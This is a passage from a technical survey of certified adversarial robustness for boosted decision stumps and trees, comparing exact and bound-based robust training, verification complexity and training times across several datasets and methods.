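Andriushchenko and Hein compared ordinary and robust training on the same eight datasets they used to measure the gap between the exact and bounded errors. Three datasets contain tables of measurements (breast-cancer, diabetes and cod-rna), and the rest contain images of digits, shoes or traffic signs. They set aside 20% of each training set to choose the number of stumps, up to 300, and calculated the exact robust error on separate test data. Each pair in the table gives the clean error, measured on unshifted inputs, followed by the robust error, both in per cent.

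| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Exact robust loss | Term-by-term bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 / 98.5 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 4.4 / 10.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 / 54.5 | 27.3 / 31.8 | 28.6 / 33.1 |
| Cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7 / 42.8 | 11.2 / 22.6 | 11.2 / 22.4 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 85.4 | 0.7 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 3.7 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 / 99.9 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 3.0 / 9.1 |
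| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 / 100 | 5.7 / 10.8 | 6.2 / 11.8 |
| Signs, 100 vs roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 6.7 | 2.8 / 8.9 |
| Signs, 30 vs 70 | 8/255 | 11.3 / 53.7 | 12.9 / 27.6 | 12.7 / 26.9 |

Exact robust training lowered the robust error and raised the clean error on every dataset. The trade-off was very favourable on breast-cancer. An adversary could defeat the ordinary stumps on 135 of the 137 test cases and the robust stumps on 15, while the number of clean errors rose only from four to seven. On cod-rna the robust error fell by about half, but the clean error more than doubled. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely shifts of size ε are in practice.

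Computing the worst case exactly can't account for all of these gains, since training on the bound did about as well. The exact method had the lower robust error on four datasets and the higher one on three, with a tie on breast-cancer. Its clearest advantage was on the signs for 100 and roadworks, 6.7% against 8.9%. On cod-rna it was 0.2 percentage points worse, which is roughly 500 of the test points. The exact method can do worse because its update minimises a surrogate on the training points, and neither a lower surrogate loss nor a lower training loss guarantees fewer robust errors on new data. The certificate for an individual test input is exact however the ensemble was trained, because it depends only on the finished ensemble.

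Andriushchenko and Hein also tried adversarial training, in which half the training examples were shifted inputs found by a random-search attack. The resulting stumps had a higher robust error than the exactly trained ones on all eight datasets, for example 22.5% on MNIST 2 vs 6. Adversarial training matched the bound on diabetes, at 33.1%, and did better than it on the signs for 100 and roadworks, at 7.7%. Their conclusion that both of their methods win by a large margin is therefore too strong for the bound. The comparison also changes two things at once, because adversarial training used a weaker attack and left half the training examples unshifted. The earlier robust stumps of Chen and colleagues, which approximate the worst case, did worse than the exact method on every dataset except diabetes.

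### Why the bound gave up so little

Training on the bound took about a quarter of the time on average, partly because the bound needs only one weight per point. With a single weight, the adversary switches sides at w_r = 0 for every point within reach of the threshold. Fixing the sign of w_r therefore determines the adversary's choice at every point and gives closed formulas for both w_l and w_r. The algorithm solves the problem once for each sign and keeps the better result, so it doesn't need bisection.

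The bound-trained stumps' certified robust error also equalled their exact robust error on all eight datasets. This includes the one apparent exception, MNIST 1 vs 5, where the conference version of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper gives 3.7% for both. The two errors differ only if some point has a positive worst-case margin but a bound at or below zero, so they can agree even when the bound is well below the true margin at every point.

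Ensemble size probably matters too. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained on the exact loss, they used validation data to select the ensemble, which gave one stump for diabetes and two for breast-cancer. With one stump the bound is exact by definition. The image classifiers had between 83 and 274 stumps, but these could be spread over 784 or 3,072 coordinates, and stumps on different coordinates cause no gap under ℓ∞ shifts.

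MNIST's pixel values also help keep the bound close to the true margin. More than 80% of them are exactly 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, the adversary can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7, so on these pixels it cannot change the output of a stump whose threshold lies between those values. Such a stump contributes the same amount to the bound as to the true margin. Andriushchenko and Hein found that their robust trees for 2 vs 6 split almost entirely in this range, and the same reason for splitting there applies to robust stumps.

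None of this would keep the bound tight if the data had few coordinates, with values spread evenly over their range, and the ensemble had hundreds of stumps whose jumps point in opposite directions. Of the eight datasets, cod-rna comes closest to this case, with eight coordinates, but its robust ensemble had only 16 stumps, so the experiments hardly test the bound under these conditions.

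## How is the loss bounded when the weak learners are trees?

Exact training works for stumps because each stump depends on a single coordinate, so the adversary can choose the perturbation of each coordinate separately. The output of a deeper tree depends on several coordinates at once. Suppose a tree outputs −0.5 if x₁ and x₂ are both below 0.4, and 1 otherwise. A point at (0.5, 0.5) has label +1, and ε is 0.2. Moving either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, but moving both can lower it by 1.5, so adding up the effects of separate moves would miss this attack.

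We now add a second tree, which outputs −0.5 if x₁ is below 0.4 and x₂ is at least 0.6, and 1 otherwise. The adversary can reach the bad leaf of either tree but not both, because the two leaves require different values of x₂. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.5, and the point is robust. In general, finding this margin means searching for one leaf per tree such that all the chosen leaves and the ball share a point. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, there are 16¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the problem is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore train trees on the term-by-term bound, which adds up each tree's separate worst case. For these two trees the bound is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the point counts as a failure in the certified error even though it is robust.

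### The worst leaf within reach

Finding the minimum for a single tree with l leaves takes O(l) steps. Each leaf covers a box, and the ℓ∞ ball around x is also a box, so the adversary can reach a leaf if the two boxes overlap on every coordinate. The algorithm starts at the root. At a split on coordinate j with threshold b, it goes left if x_j − ε is below b and right if x_j + ε is at least b, following both branches if both conditions hold. It then takes the lowest value of y times the output among the leaves it reaches. Adding up these minimums for all the trees gives the bound B(x, y).

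The bound is exact for each tree, because a perturbed input reaches only one leaf, and it is loose only when no single shift is worst for every tree. One tree can therefore have a tighter bound than several stumps. In the earlier example of a loose bound, two of the three stumps split the first coordinate, at 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum was 1, 3 and 1 on the three intervals of that coordinate, but the bound was −1. A single tree with both splits and leaf values of 1, 3 and 1 computes the same function, and its bound is 1, the true worst-case margin.

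### Fitting a new tree

Before each round, the algorithm stores B(xᵢ, yᵢ) for every training point and uses exp(−B(xᵢ, yᵢ)) as the point's fixed weight. Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an adversary, so Andriushchenko and Hein's method, like most tree-building software, works from the root down and picks the best split at one node at a time.

At each node, the algorithm considers the points that some allowed shift can bring there. For a candidate split on coordinate j at threshold b, the outputs are again w_l on the left and w_l + w_r on the right. The jump w_r contributes to a point's worst-case margin as follows:

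- y·w_r if x_j is more than ε above b,
- 0 if x_j is more than ε below b,
- the smaller of 0 and y·w_r if b is within reach.

If w_r is positive, the adversary keeps points with label +1 on the left whenever it can and moves points with label −1 to the right. If w_r is negative, it does the opposite. Once the sign is fixed, every point therefore belongs to one side. Let P_l and N_l be the total weights of the positive and negative points on the left, and P_r and N_r those on the right. The node's loss is

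P_l·exp(−w_l) + N_l·exp(w_l) + P_r·exp(−w_l − w_r) + N_r·exp(w_l + w_r).

The bound is lowest when the left output is ½ ln(P_l/N_l) and the right output is ½ ln(P_r/N_r). Its value is then 2√(P_l·N_l) + 2√(P_r·N_r). If these outputs give w_r the opposite sign from the one assumed, the best choice under that assumption is w_r = 0. As with stumps, the algorithm keeps the better of the two signs, then tries the other thresholds and coordinates.

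An ordinary tree sends each point to one child node. Here, a point goes to both if a perturbation could move it across the threshold, so the two branches share some points even though the algorithm splits each branch independently.

### How a good split can make the tree worse

Because of the shared points, choosing the best split at every node can still raise the bound for the whole tree. For example, with twelve points, an empty ensemble and ε = 0.1, every point starts with a weight of 1, so the total loss is 12.

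| Points | Position (x₁, x₂) | No tree | Root split only | Both splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with label −1 | (0.15, 0.2) | 5 | 3.873 | 3.873 |
| Three with label +1 | (0.30, 0.2) | 3 | 3.873 | 3.873 |
| One of each label | (0.45, 0.2) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| One of each label | (0.45, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 11.746 | 12.246 |

The best first split is on x₁ at 0.30. The adversary can move the three positive points in the middle to either side of the split, and it keeps them on the left, along with five negative points. The left output is ½ ln(3/5) ≈ −0.255 and the right output is 0.

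The algorithm then moves to the right-hand node. Seven points can reach it, the four at x₁ = 0.45 and the three from the middle, and with an output of 0 their loss there is 7. Splitting the node on x₂ at 0.5 reduces its loss to 6, because the lower half has four positive points and one negative, and its output rises to ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.693. But the split doesn't reduce the middle points' actual loss, because the adversary still sends them to the left leaf. The higher output only affects the two points at (0.45, 0.2), whose combined loss rises from 2 to 2.5. The finished tree has a loss of 12.246, which is worse than adding no tree.

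Andriushchenko and Hein solve this by pruning each tree after building it. They work upward from the leaves and remove splits according to the bound on the training loss of the whole tree. In the example, this removes the split on x₂ and leaves a stump with a loss of 11.746. In the extreme case, which they report is very rare, pruning leaves only the root split. A single split has no second branch to interfere with it, and its outputs minimise the bound exactly. Since setting both outputs to zero would leave the loss unchanged, the best stump cannot raise the loss, and it lowers the loss whenever any stump can.

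So every added tree lowers the bound on the robust training loss, as long as some stump would lower it. The guarantee doesn't cover the robust error, even on the training points, or the exact robust loss, which can rise while the bound falls.

### Trees of depth 4 on eight datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein tested trees on the same eight datasets as the stumps. They compared their method with ordinary training, the same kind of adversarial training as before, and the robust trees of Chen and colleagues. The table gives the clean, robust and certified errors in per cent, but omits the certified error for Chen and colleagues' trees. A mixed-integer solver computed the robust errors.

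| Dataset | ε | Term-by-term bound | Chen and colleagues | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 6.6 / 6.6 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.0 / 27.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 81.0 / 81.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 27.3 / 35.7 / 35.7 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 26.6 / 46.8 / 46.8 | 22.7 / 55.2 / 61.7 |
| Cod-rna | 0.025 | 6.9 / 21.3 / 21.4 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 10.9 / 24.8 / 24.8 | 3.4 / 37.6 / 47.1 |
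| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 / 1.4 | 0.3 / 2.9 | 1.3 / 9.0 / 9.5 | 0.1 / 90.7 / 96.0 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 2.3 / 15.1 / 15.9 | 0.4 / 89.6 / 100 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 3.6 / 8.0 / 8.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 5.5 / 14.1 / 14.2 | 1.7 / 99.8 / 99.9 |
| Signs, 100 vs roadworks | 8/255 | 2.6 / 4.7 / 4.7 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 1.0 / 8.4 / 8.4 | 0.9 / 6.0 / 6.1 |
| Signs, 30 vs 70 | 8/255 | 13.8 / 20.9 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 28.8 | 16.2 / 26.7 / 26.8 | 14.2 / 31.4 / 32.6 |

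(The 37.6% for ordinary trees on cod-rna is probably a slip. In the more detailed results it is the error caused by an attack, and the exact robust error is 41.6%.)

The trees trained on the bound had the lowest robust error on every dataset. Even their certified error, which may overcount failures, was below the exact robust error of every other method. On breast-cancer, an adversary could make them misclassify nine of the 137 test cases, compared with 18 for Chen and colleagues' trees and 111 for ordinary trees. The bound was also tight for these trees, with certified error at most half a percentage point above exact robust error. For ordinary trees on MNIST 2 vs 6, the gap was more than ten points.

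It is harder to tell how much of the lead over Chen and colleagues comes from the bound, since their method also uses a different loss function. Chen and colleagues' trees had lower clean error on five datasets, by more than five points on diabetes, so the bound-trained trees may have traded some clean accuracy for robustness. But the clean errors were equal on breast-cancer, and the bound-trained trees had both better clean accuracy and better robustness on cod-rna and MNIST 1 vs 5.

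Trees trained on the bound also had a lower robust error than stumps trained on the exact loss on seven of the eight datasets. On MNIST 2 vs 6, the robust error fell from 9.2% to 3.8% and the clean error from 3.0% to 0.7%. Here a richer weak learner helped more than an exact loss. On diabetes, the exception, the exact stumps had a robust error of 31.8% and the trees 35.7%. Trees of depth 4 did better than trees of depth 2 on every dataset, but at depth 8 the robust error on the signs for 100 and roadworks rose from 4.7% to 10.6%.

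### Is an upper bound the better target?

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the shifts an attack finds. This is a lower bound on the robust loss, so it may be small only because the attack was weak. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that it makes more sense to minimise an upper bound, since the robust loss can't exceed it. They also argue that their bound is tight and tractable enough to make adversarial training unnecessary for boosted trees.

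Measuring robustness with an attack can rank the two training methods wrongly, as it did for the depth-8 trees trained on the signs for 100 and roadworks. Their exact robust error was 13.3% with adversarial training and 10.6% with bound training, but the attack caused errors on only 6.1% and 10.5% of the test images. At depth 4, the bound-trained trees did better on all eight datasets, even when judged only by their errors under attack.

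As with the stumps, though, this comparison does not isolate the choice of bound, because the adversarial training used a weak attack and included clean examples. Validation also often selected very small adversarially trained ensembles, such as three trees for breast-cancer and one for diabetes. Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that there may be a better way to combine adversarial training with boosting.

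Neural networks are a harder case because their upper bounds are looser. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, and the ranges tend to widen with each layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained networks with a weighted sum of this bound and a loss at attacked inputs, which trains the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The sum is not an upper bound on the robust loss, so a low value does not guarantee robustness, and a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

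The mixed loss gave higher certified accuracy, the share of test images that a verifier proves robust, than the interval bound alone. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the mixed loss reached 65.1% and the interval bound 56.0%. At ε = 8/255 the difference nearly disappeared, with 35.8% and 35.3%. Tightening the bound does not always help, either. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds have worked best for training networks because they are smoother and more continuous, and so easier to minimise.

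Minimising only the lower bound fails in a different way. The resulting network may be robust on many images, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable amount of computing time. At 8/255, the adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues withstood a strong set of attacks on 42.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 36.7% for the network trained with the mixed loss. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the teacher within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma likewise certified none of the first 500 images for a teacher at this radius.

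Andriushchenko and Hein's argument therefore holds for bounds that are both tight and easy to minimise, but not for bounds in general. In their two-class experiments with depth-4 trees, the certified error was so close to the exact robust error that a mixed loss could have improved little. A mixed loss might help where the trees' bound is loose, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Ten classes, in 2019 and 2026

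Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on datasets with ten classes. Their trees had a certified error of 12.46% on MNIST, where they were up to 30 levels deep, and 74.69% on CIFAR-10, where they were up to four. These errors were lower than those of several certified networks from 2018 and 2019, but higher than those of the best, which used interval bounds. The next table lists these results with those of the networks in Melis and colleagues' 2026 comparison, at the same radii. Each pair gives the clean and certified error in per cent.

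| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 2019 | 2.68 / 12.46 | 58.46 / 74.69 |
| Best network in the 2019 comparison | 1.66 / 8.05 | 50.51 / 67.96 |
| Mixed-loss network of Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 1.15 / 6.02 | 46.31 / 64.16 |
| SortNet, as listed in 2026 | 1.54 / 6.60 | 45.16 / 59.61 |

The mixed-loss network has the lowest certified error that Melis and colleagues list for standard networks, whose ReLU units replace negative values with zero. SortNet is an older, specialised design whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do. It may not hold the overall record, since De Palma notes that networks of this kind improve further with artificially generated training data.

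The 2019 trees now have about twice the certified error of the best network in the table on MNIST, and their certified error on CIFAR-10 is 15 points higher. Andriushchenko and Hein had taken the close results of 2019 as a sign that certified networks were so heavily regularised that they did no better than simple trees that use individual pixels. This is no longer true on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the networks now also do better than the trees, but certification still comes with a much higher clean error. The adversarially trained teacher has a clean error of 26.5%, about 20 points below that of the certified network it helped to train.

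The trees' 12.46% error on MNIST is also lower than the 15.8% that the term-by-term bound can certify. The 12.46% matches the exact robust error, which took a solver five and a half days to compute, while the bound took 4.6 seconds. On Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of clothing images, the exact error at ε = 0.1 was 23.2% and the bound gave 25.9%. These gaps are much larger than in the two-class experiments. One likely reason is that comparing two classes involves the trees of both ensembles, so the bound has more terms whose worst-case shifts can conflict.

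### Clean errors and the position of the thresholds

At the radii in the eight-dataset table, robust training gave trees a higher error on clean inputs than ordinary training did on six datasets, the same error on breast-cancer and a slightly lower one on the signs for 30 and 70. The largest increases were on diabetes, from 22.7% to 27.3%, and cod-rna, from 3.4% to 6.9%. Andriushchenko and Hein had already chosen smaller radii for these two datasets than Chen and colleagues, so that the clean error of robust models could stay comparable to that of ordinary ones.

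They also varied ε on three datasets: diabetes, cod-rna and the shoe images. The clean error increased with ε, except on the shoe images, where robust training lowered it slightly over a range of radii. Some loss is unavoidable once the balls around points with opposite labels overlap, as with the five points on a line at ε = 0.15. A larger ε also rules out more thresholds. If two groups of points differ by 0.1 on a coordinate, a split between them is useful at ε = 0.04, but at ε = 0.06 the adversary can move points from at least one group across it.

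On MNIST 2 vs 6, the ordinary trees split mostly at thresholds near 0 or 1, while the robust trees split between 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.02 separates black pixels from faint grey ones, which may help on clean images, but at ε = 0.3 the adversary can push any black pixel across it, so robust training avoids such splits. On the traffic signs, where ε is only 8/255, the robust trees can split much closer to the ends of the range, and many of their thresholds lie between 0.03 and 0.97. Adversarial training also moved many of the MNIST thresholds towards the middle but left many near 0 and 1, probably because the attack does not find every weak split.

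Moving the thresholds protects only against perturbations within the ball. On the 100 and roadworks traffic signs, all the models relied mainly on a few pixels, and Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting the whole image sideways by several pixels would ruin the models' accuracy. The certificate does not cover such a shift, because the shift can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255.

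## How much computation does robust boosting need?

Robust boosting has to search for good splits during training and then find the worst-case margins of the finished ensemble. For trees, finding those margins exactly can take longer than training.

### Why exact evaluation is hard

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that evaluating a tree ensemble's robustness exactly is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT, a logic problem, as a tree ensemble. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every one of m clauses such as "A or not B or C". Each variable becomes a coordinate, which counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a small tree that outputs −m on the one path where the whole clause is false and 1 everywhere else. The outputs add up to m if an input satisfies every clause, and to at most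 −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. A fast way to decide whether the sum can be positive would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. When ε is large enough to move every coordinate across 0.5, deciding whether the sum can be positive is the same as deciding whether a point is robust.

Kantchelian and colleagues also devised the exact method that most later work uses, a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each split condition, such as x₁ < 0.4, gets a variable that is 1 if the shifted input meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1. The constraints have three jobs:

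- Conditions on one coordinate must agree, so an input below 0.4 also counts as below 0.6.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and the conditions on the path to that leaf must hold.
- The values of the active leaves must add up to the wrong sign.

The program then looks for the smallest shift that satisfies all of this.

The integer program grows only in proportion to the ensemble, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially. A solver usually starts by allowing fractions in place of 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but gives the adversary too much freedom. For example, suppose the adversary can move each of three coordinates to either side of 0.5. One tree outputs −1 if x₁ is below 0.5 and x₂ is not, another if x₂ is below and x₃ is not, and a third if x₃ is below and x₁ is not. All other leaves output 1. No two trees can output −1 together, so the worst-case margin is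 1. With every condition set to ½, however, all three −1 leaves can be half active, which lowers the margin to 0. The solver has to fix x₁ on one side, solve again, and repeat this for the other side. Those two cases are enough here, but k undecided conditions may require 2ᵏ cases.

On images of the digits 2 and 6, Kantchelian and colleagues could find optimal attacks on 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4. When they tried the same on 1,000 trees of depth 6 trained to resist attacks, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

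### Stumps under other norms

Stumps avoid this problem under ℓ∞ shifts, but certifying them exactly is NP-complete under ℓp shifts for every finite p above zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* using the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Similarly, the adversary must choose which stumps to flip within a single budget shared by all coordinates.

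Suppose an adversary has an ℓ1 budget of 1, the margin is 1.2, and there are three stumps on different coordinates. Flipping the first stump uses 0.6 of the budget and lowers the margin by 1.0. Flipping either of the others uses 0.5 and lowers it by 0.7. The first stump lowers the margin most per unit of budget, but flipping it leaves too little budget to flip another, and the margin is still 0.2. Flipping the other two uses the whole budget and brings the margin to −0.2. With many stumps, no known fast method always finds the best combination.

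The worst-case attack is again easy to compute under the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many coordinates the adversary changes. Every change counts equally toward the adversary's limit, so the algorithm finds the most harmful value for each coordinate, sorts the d resulting reductions in margin and adds up the largest ones. This takes O(T + d log d) steps for T stumps. Wang and colleagues applied the algorithm to stumps trained against ℓ∞ shifts and found that changing a single feature raised the error on breast-cancer data to 95.6%.

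For norms between these two extremes, the algorithm divides the budget into P steps and processes the coordinates one at a time. For each amount of budget, it records the lowest margin the adversary can reach using the coordinates processed so far. It rounds in the adversary's favour, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case margin. The paper gives the running time as O(Pd + T) per input, but comparing every threshold once at each budget level makes it O(P(d + T)). For ensembles of 20 stumps under ℓ1 shifts, the certified error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact error, and the method was 40 to 120 times faster than the mixed-integer program.

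That speed makes the bound usable in training. On breast-cancer data with an ℓ1 radius of 1, stumps trained with the bound had a robust error of 35.8%, compared with 99.3% for stumps trained against ℓ∞ shifts of 0.3. On MNIST 2 vs 6 at the same ℓ1 radius, the robust error fell from 44.2% to 33.5%, but the clean error rose from 3.9% to 7.7%. For trees, Wang and colleagues use the term-by-term bound instead.

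### Cheaper ways to choose a split

Training doesn't require exact margins, but for each candidate split, the learner still has to work out which side of the threshold the adversary will put each point that lies within ε of it. With k such points, there are 2ᵏ possible placements.

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) start with the scores that ordinary trees use, such as information gain, which measures how well a split separates the labels. They look for the split with the highest score after an adversary has lowered each split's score as much as possible. In their ten-point example, a horizontal split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but an attack could make it misclassify all of them. A vertical split classifies 70% correctly under any attack.

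Their algorithm only approximates the adversary's best placement of the points near the threshold. One version goes through these points and moves each one across if this lowers the score, which takes O(n²) steps per coordinate. The version for boosted trees checks only four placements: leaving the points alone, moving them all left, moving them all right, and swapping the two sides. This keeps the running time close to that of XGBoost, but the adversary's best placement may not be among the four.

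Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a formula for the worst placement under another common score, Gini impurity. For two classes, it is 0 on a side with only one label and 0.5 on a side with an even mix, and a split's score is the average over both sides, weighted by their numbers of points. The adversary does the most damage by making the mix of labels the same on both sides. If only malicious points can move, the number to place on the left is

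x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀).

Here L₀ and L₁ are the benign and malicious points fixed on the left, R₀ and R₁ are those fixed on the right, and I₁ is the number of malicious points that can fall on either side. The algorithm rounds x and keeps it between 0 and I₁.

Suppose a split has four benign points and one malicious point fixed on the left, and four benign and three malicious points fixed on the right. Four more malicious points start on the right but can cross to the left. Before the attack, the split has an impurity of 0.418. The formula gives x = 3, so the adversary moves three points, which leaves four of each kind on both sides. This raises the impurity to 0.5 and makes the split useless. Moving all four would give only 0.492, so a search that considered moving only all or none of them would slightly underestimate the impurity the adversary can cause.

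The GROOT algorithm evaluates this formula at up to 3n candidate thresholds, with constant work at each. Sorting the candidates takes the most time, so the total is O(n log n) per feature. The user can also set separate perturbation limits for each feature, or allow only malicious inputs to be perturbed. The second option suits spam filtering because honest senders don't try to look like spammers.

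GROOT gives no guarantee for the whole tree. After choosing the split in the example, it would pick three of the four movable points at random, send them left, and grow the two branches from that arrangement. But a real adversary can choose a side for each point after seeing the finished tree. Low worst-case impurity at every node therefore does not bound the tree's robust error, which needs a separate certificate.

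TREANT, an older method, directly optimises a loss under attack and allows more varied attacks. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains that this flexibility makes TREANT slower, because it runs an iterative solver for each split. Vos and Verwer report that GROOT is two orders of magnitude faster.

Guo and colleagues build their fast provably robust tree directly on the robust 0-1 loss, which can be quick to compute. Suppose a split predicts −1 on the left and +1 on the right. A point with label +1 fails if x_j − ε is below the threshold, and a point with label −1 fails if x_j + ε is at or above it. As the threshold moves from left to right, each point switches between failing and not failing only once, so one sort and one pass are enough to count the robust errors at every threshold, in O(n log n) steps.

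A whole tree is harder, because it fails on a point if a perturbation can move that point into any leaf that predicts the wrong label, and there may be several such leaves. Guo and colleagues describe their method as a trade-off between optimising each node locally and optimising the tree globally, so it is not guaranteed to find the best tree. Some useful splits also don't reduce the 0-1 loss. If a node has 80 positive and 20 negative points, separating off 50 positive ones leaves the error count at 20, although it makes the next split easier. Gini impurity and the exponential loss both decrease with that split.

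| Method | What each split optimises | Steps per coordinate | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | Convex loss on unshifted points | O(n log n) | Any protection against shifts |
| Worst-case information gain, moving points one by one | Approximate worst-case score | O(n²) | The exact worst placement, and a bound on the robust error |
| Four-placement check for boosted trees | Approximate worst-case score | O(n log n) | The same, with a cruder approximation |
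| GROOT | Worst-case Gini impurity | O(n log n) | A bound on the robust error of the whole tree |
| Fast provably robust tree | Robust 0-1 loss | O(n log n) | The globally best tree, and credit for partial progress |
| Bound-based booster | Exponential loss of the term-by-term bound | O(n²) | The exact robust loss |

The O(n²) in the last row comes from summing all n losses afresh at every candidate threshold, which isn't necessary for the bound. For a fixed sign of the jump w_r, each point changes sides only once as the threshold moves, just as it does under the 0-1 loss. An implementation could therefore keep running totals of the weights on each side and evaluate every threshold in a single pass after sorting. This would give the same bound in O(n log n) time.

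### Measured training and verification times

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed eight training methods on six datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each. They first chose a test radius for each dataset, aiming for one at which an ordinary random forest (an ensemble that averages its trees) would lose about 10% of its accuracy under attack. They then tuned each method, including its training radius, for both clean and adversarial accuracy, and checked robustness with the mixed-integer program. Each method had 48 hours per dataset on one processor core, and they repeated the experiment seven times.

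The table gives the median adversarial accuracy in per cent and then the tuned model's training time in seconds. Robust RF is the forest version of Chen and colleagues' method, Robust Trees is the boosted version, and Robust Boost is Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps.

| Dataset | Ordinary boosting | GROOT forest | Robust RF | Robust Trees | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 84 / 0.10 | 86 / 0.40 | 88 / 0.48 | 87 / 0.24 | 83 / 11.3 |
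| Ionosphere | 80 / 0.19 | 92 / 0.53 | 88 / 0.28 | 80 / 0.29 | 90 / 36.4 |
| German credit | 66 / 0.22 | 69 / 0.57 | 71 / 0.15 | 70 / 0.37 | 72 / 15.4 |
| Adult (income) | 81 / 0.35 | 84 / 0.63 | 85 / 0.89 | 85 / 0.35 | 85 / 287 |
| Microsoft malware | 45 / 1.86 | 58 / 3.20 | 57 / 4.06 | 46 / 14.1 | 60 / 442 |
| Card fraud | 3 / 2.20 | 76 / 2.51 | 73 / 2.20 | 41 / 3.14 | 78 / 2,823 |

Robust Boost had the best or joint best adversarial accuracy on four of the six datasets, but it never beat the better of the two robust forests by more than two percentage points. On card fraud it took 47 minutes to train, while GROOT took 2.5 seconds. TREANT took nine minutes on Wine, which has 178 examples, and didn't finish within the time limit on the three largest datasets. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that GROOT and Robust RF are the most efficient choices. They couldn't explain why Robust Trees did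 so poorly on some datasets.

Gerlach and colleagues' results are less clear about which loss to prefer, because the two efficient methods train forests and the study includes no boosted version of GROOT. A model can also reach high adversarial accuracy by mostly predicting the majority class, which they suspect some ordinary boosted models did on the fraud data.

GROOT and Robust RF forests trained quickly but took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while verifying Robust Boost took about a tenth of its training time. Verification time matters during tuning because every candidate model has to be both trained and verified. Robust Boost could have been verified even faster, since sorting certifies stumps exactly under ℓ∞ shifts without a solver.

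Verification time also rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. When Gerlach and colleagues searched for a suitable test radius, using a tenth as many trees made the search 10 to over 1,000 times faster. The number of trees had little effect on the estimated radius, but deeper trees gave a smaller radius on the more complex datasets. The search can therefore use fewer trees to save time, but their depth should stay close to that of the final model.

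### Retraining on attacked examples

Developers who want to keep an ordinary booster can add attacked examples to its training data. Rajhans and Khawarey did this with XGBoost in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), using two cybersecurity datasets, one of phishing URLs and one of network intrusions. They changed training examples by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. They then added enough of the results to enlarge the training set by 25% and retrained the model.

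The paper measures success by average accuracy under attack over ten radii from 0 to 0.3. For XGBoost on the phishing data, this average rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The average rose by 0.075 on the network intrusion data, and it fell from 0.769 to 0.720 for a random forest on the phishing data. The paper doesn't report how much these changes varied between repeated runs.

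These numbers don't guarantee robustness, because a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. In the same study, XGBoost's average accuracy on the phishing data before retraining was 0.98 under one attack, ZOO, and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO estimates the slope of the model's output from tiny changes to the input, but a tree's output is flat between thresholds, so the estimates are close to zero and useless for choosing how to change the input. The score of 0.755 after retraining came from 300 test examples and 150 queries per attack, and a stronger attack could lower it.

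Protection against one kind of shift may not carry over to another. In 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues created new attacked images against the current ensemble in every boosting round, over 11 million in all. Each attack could change up to 28 pixels by any amount. The final ensemble was much harder to fool by changing a few pixels and slightly more accurate on clean images, but it was easier to fool than the original under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts.

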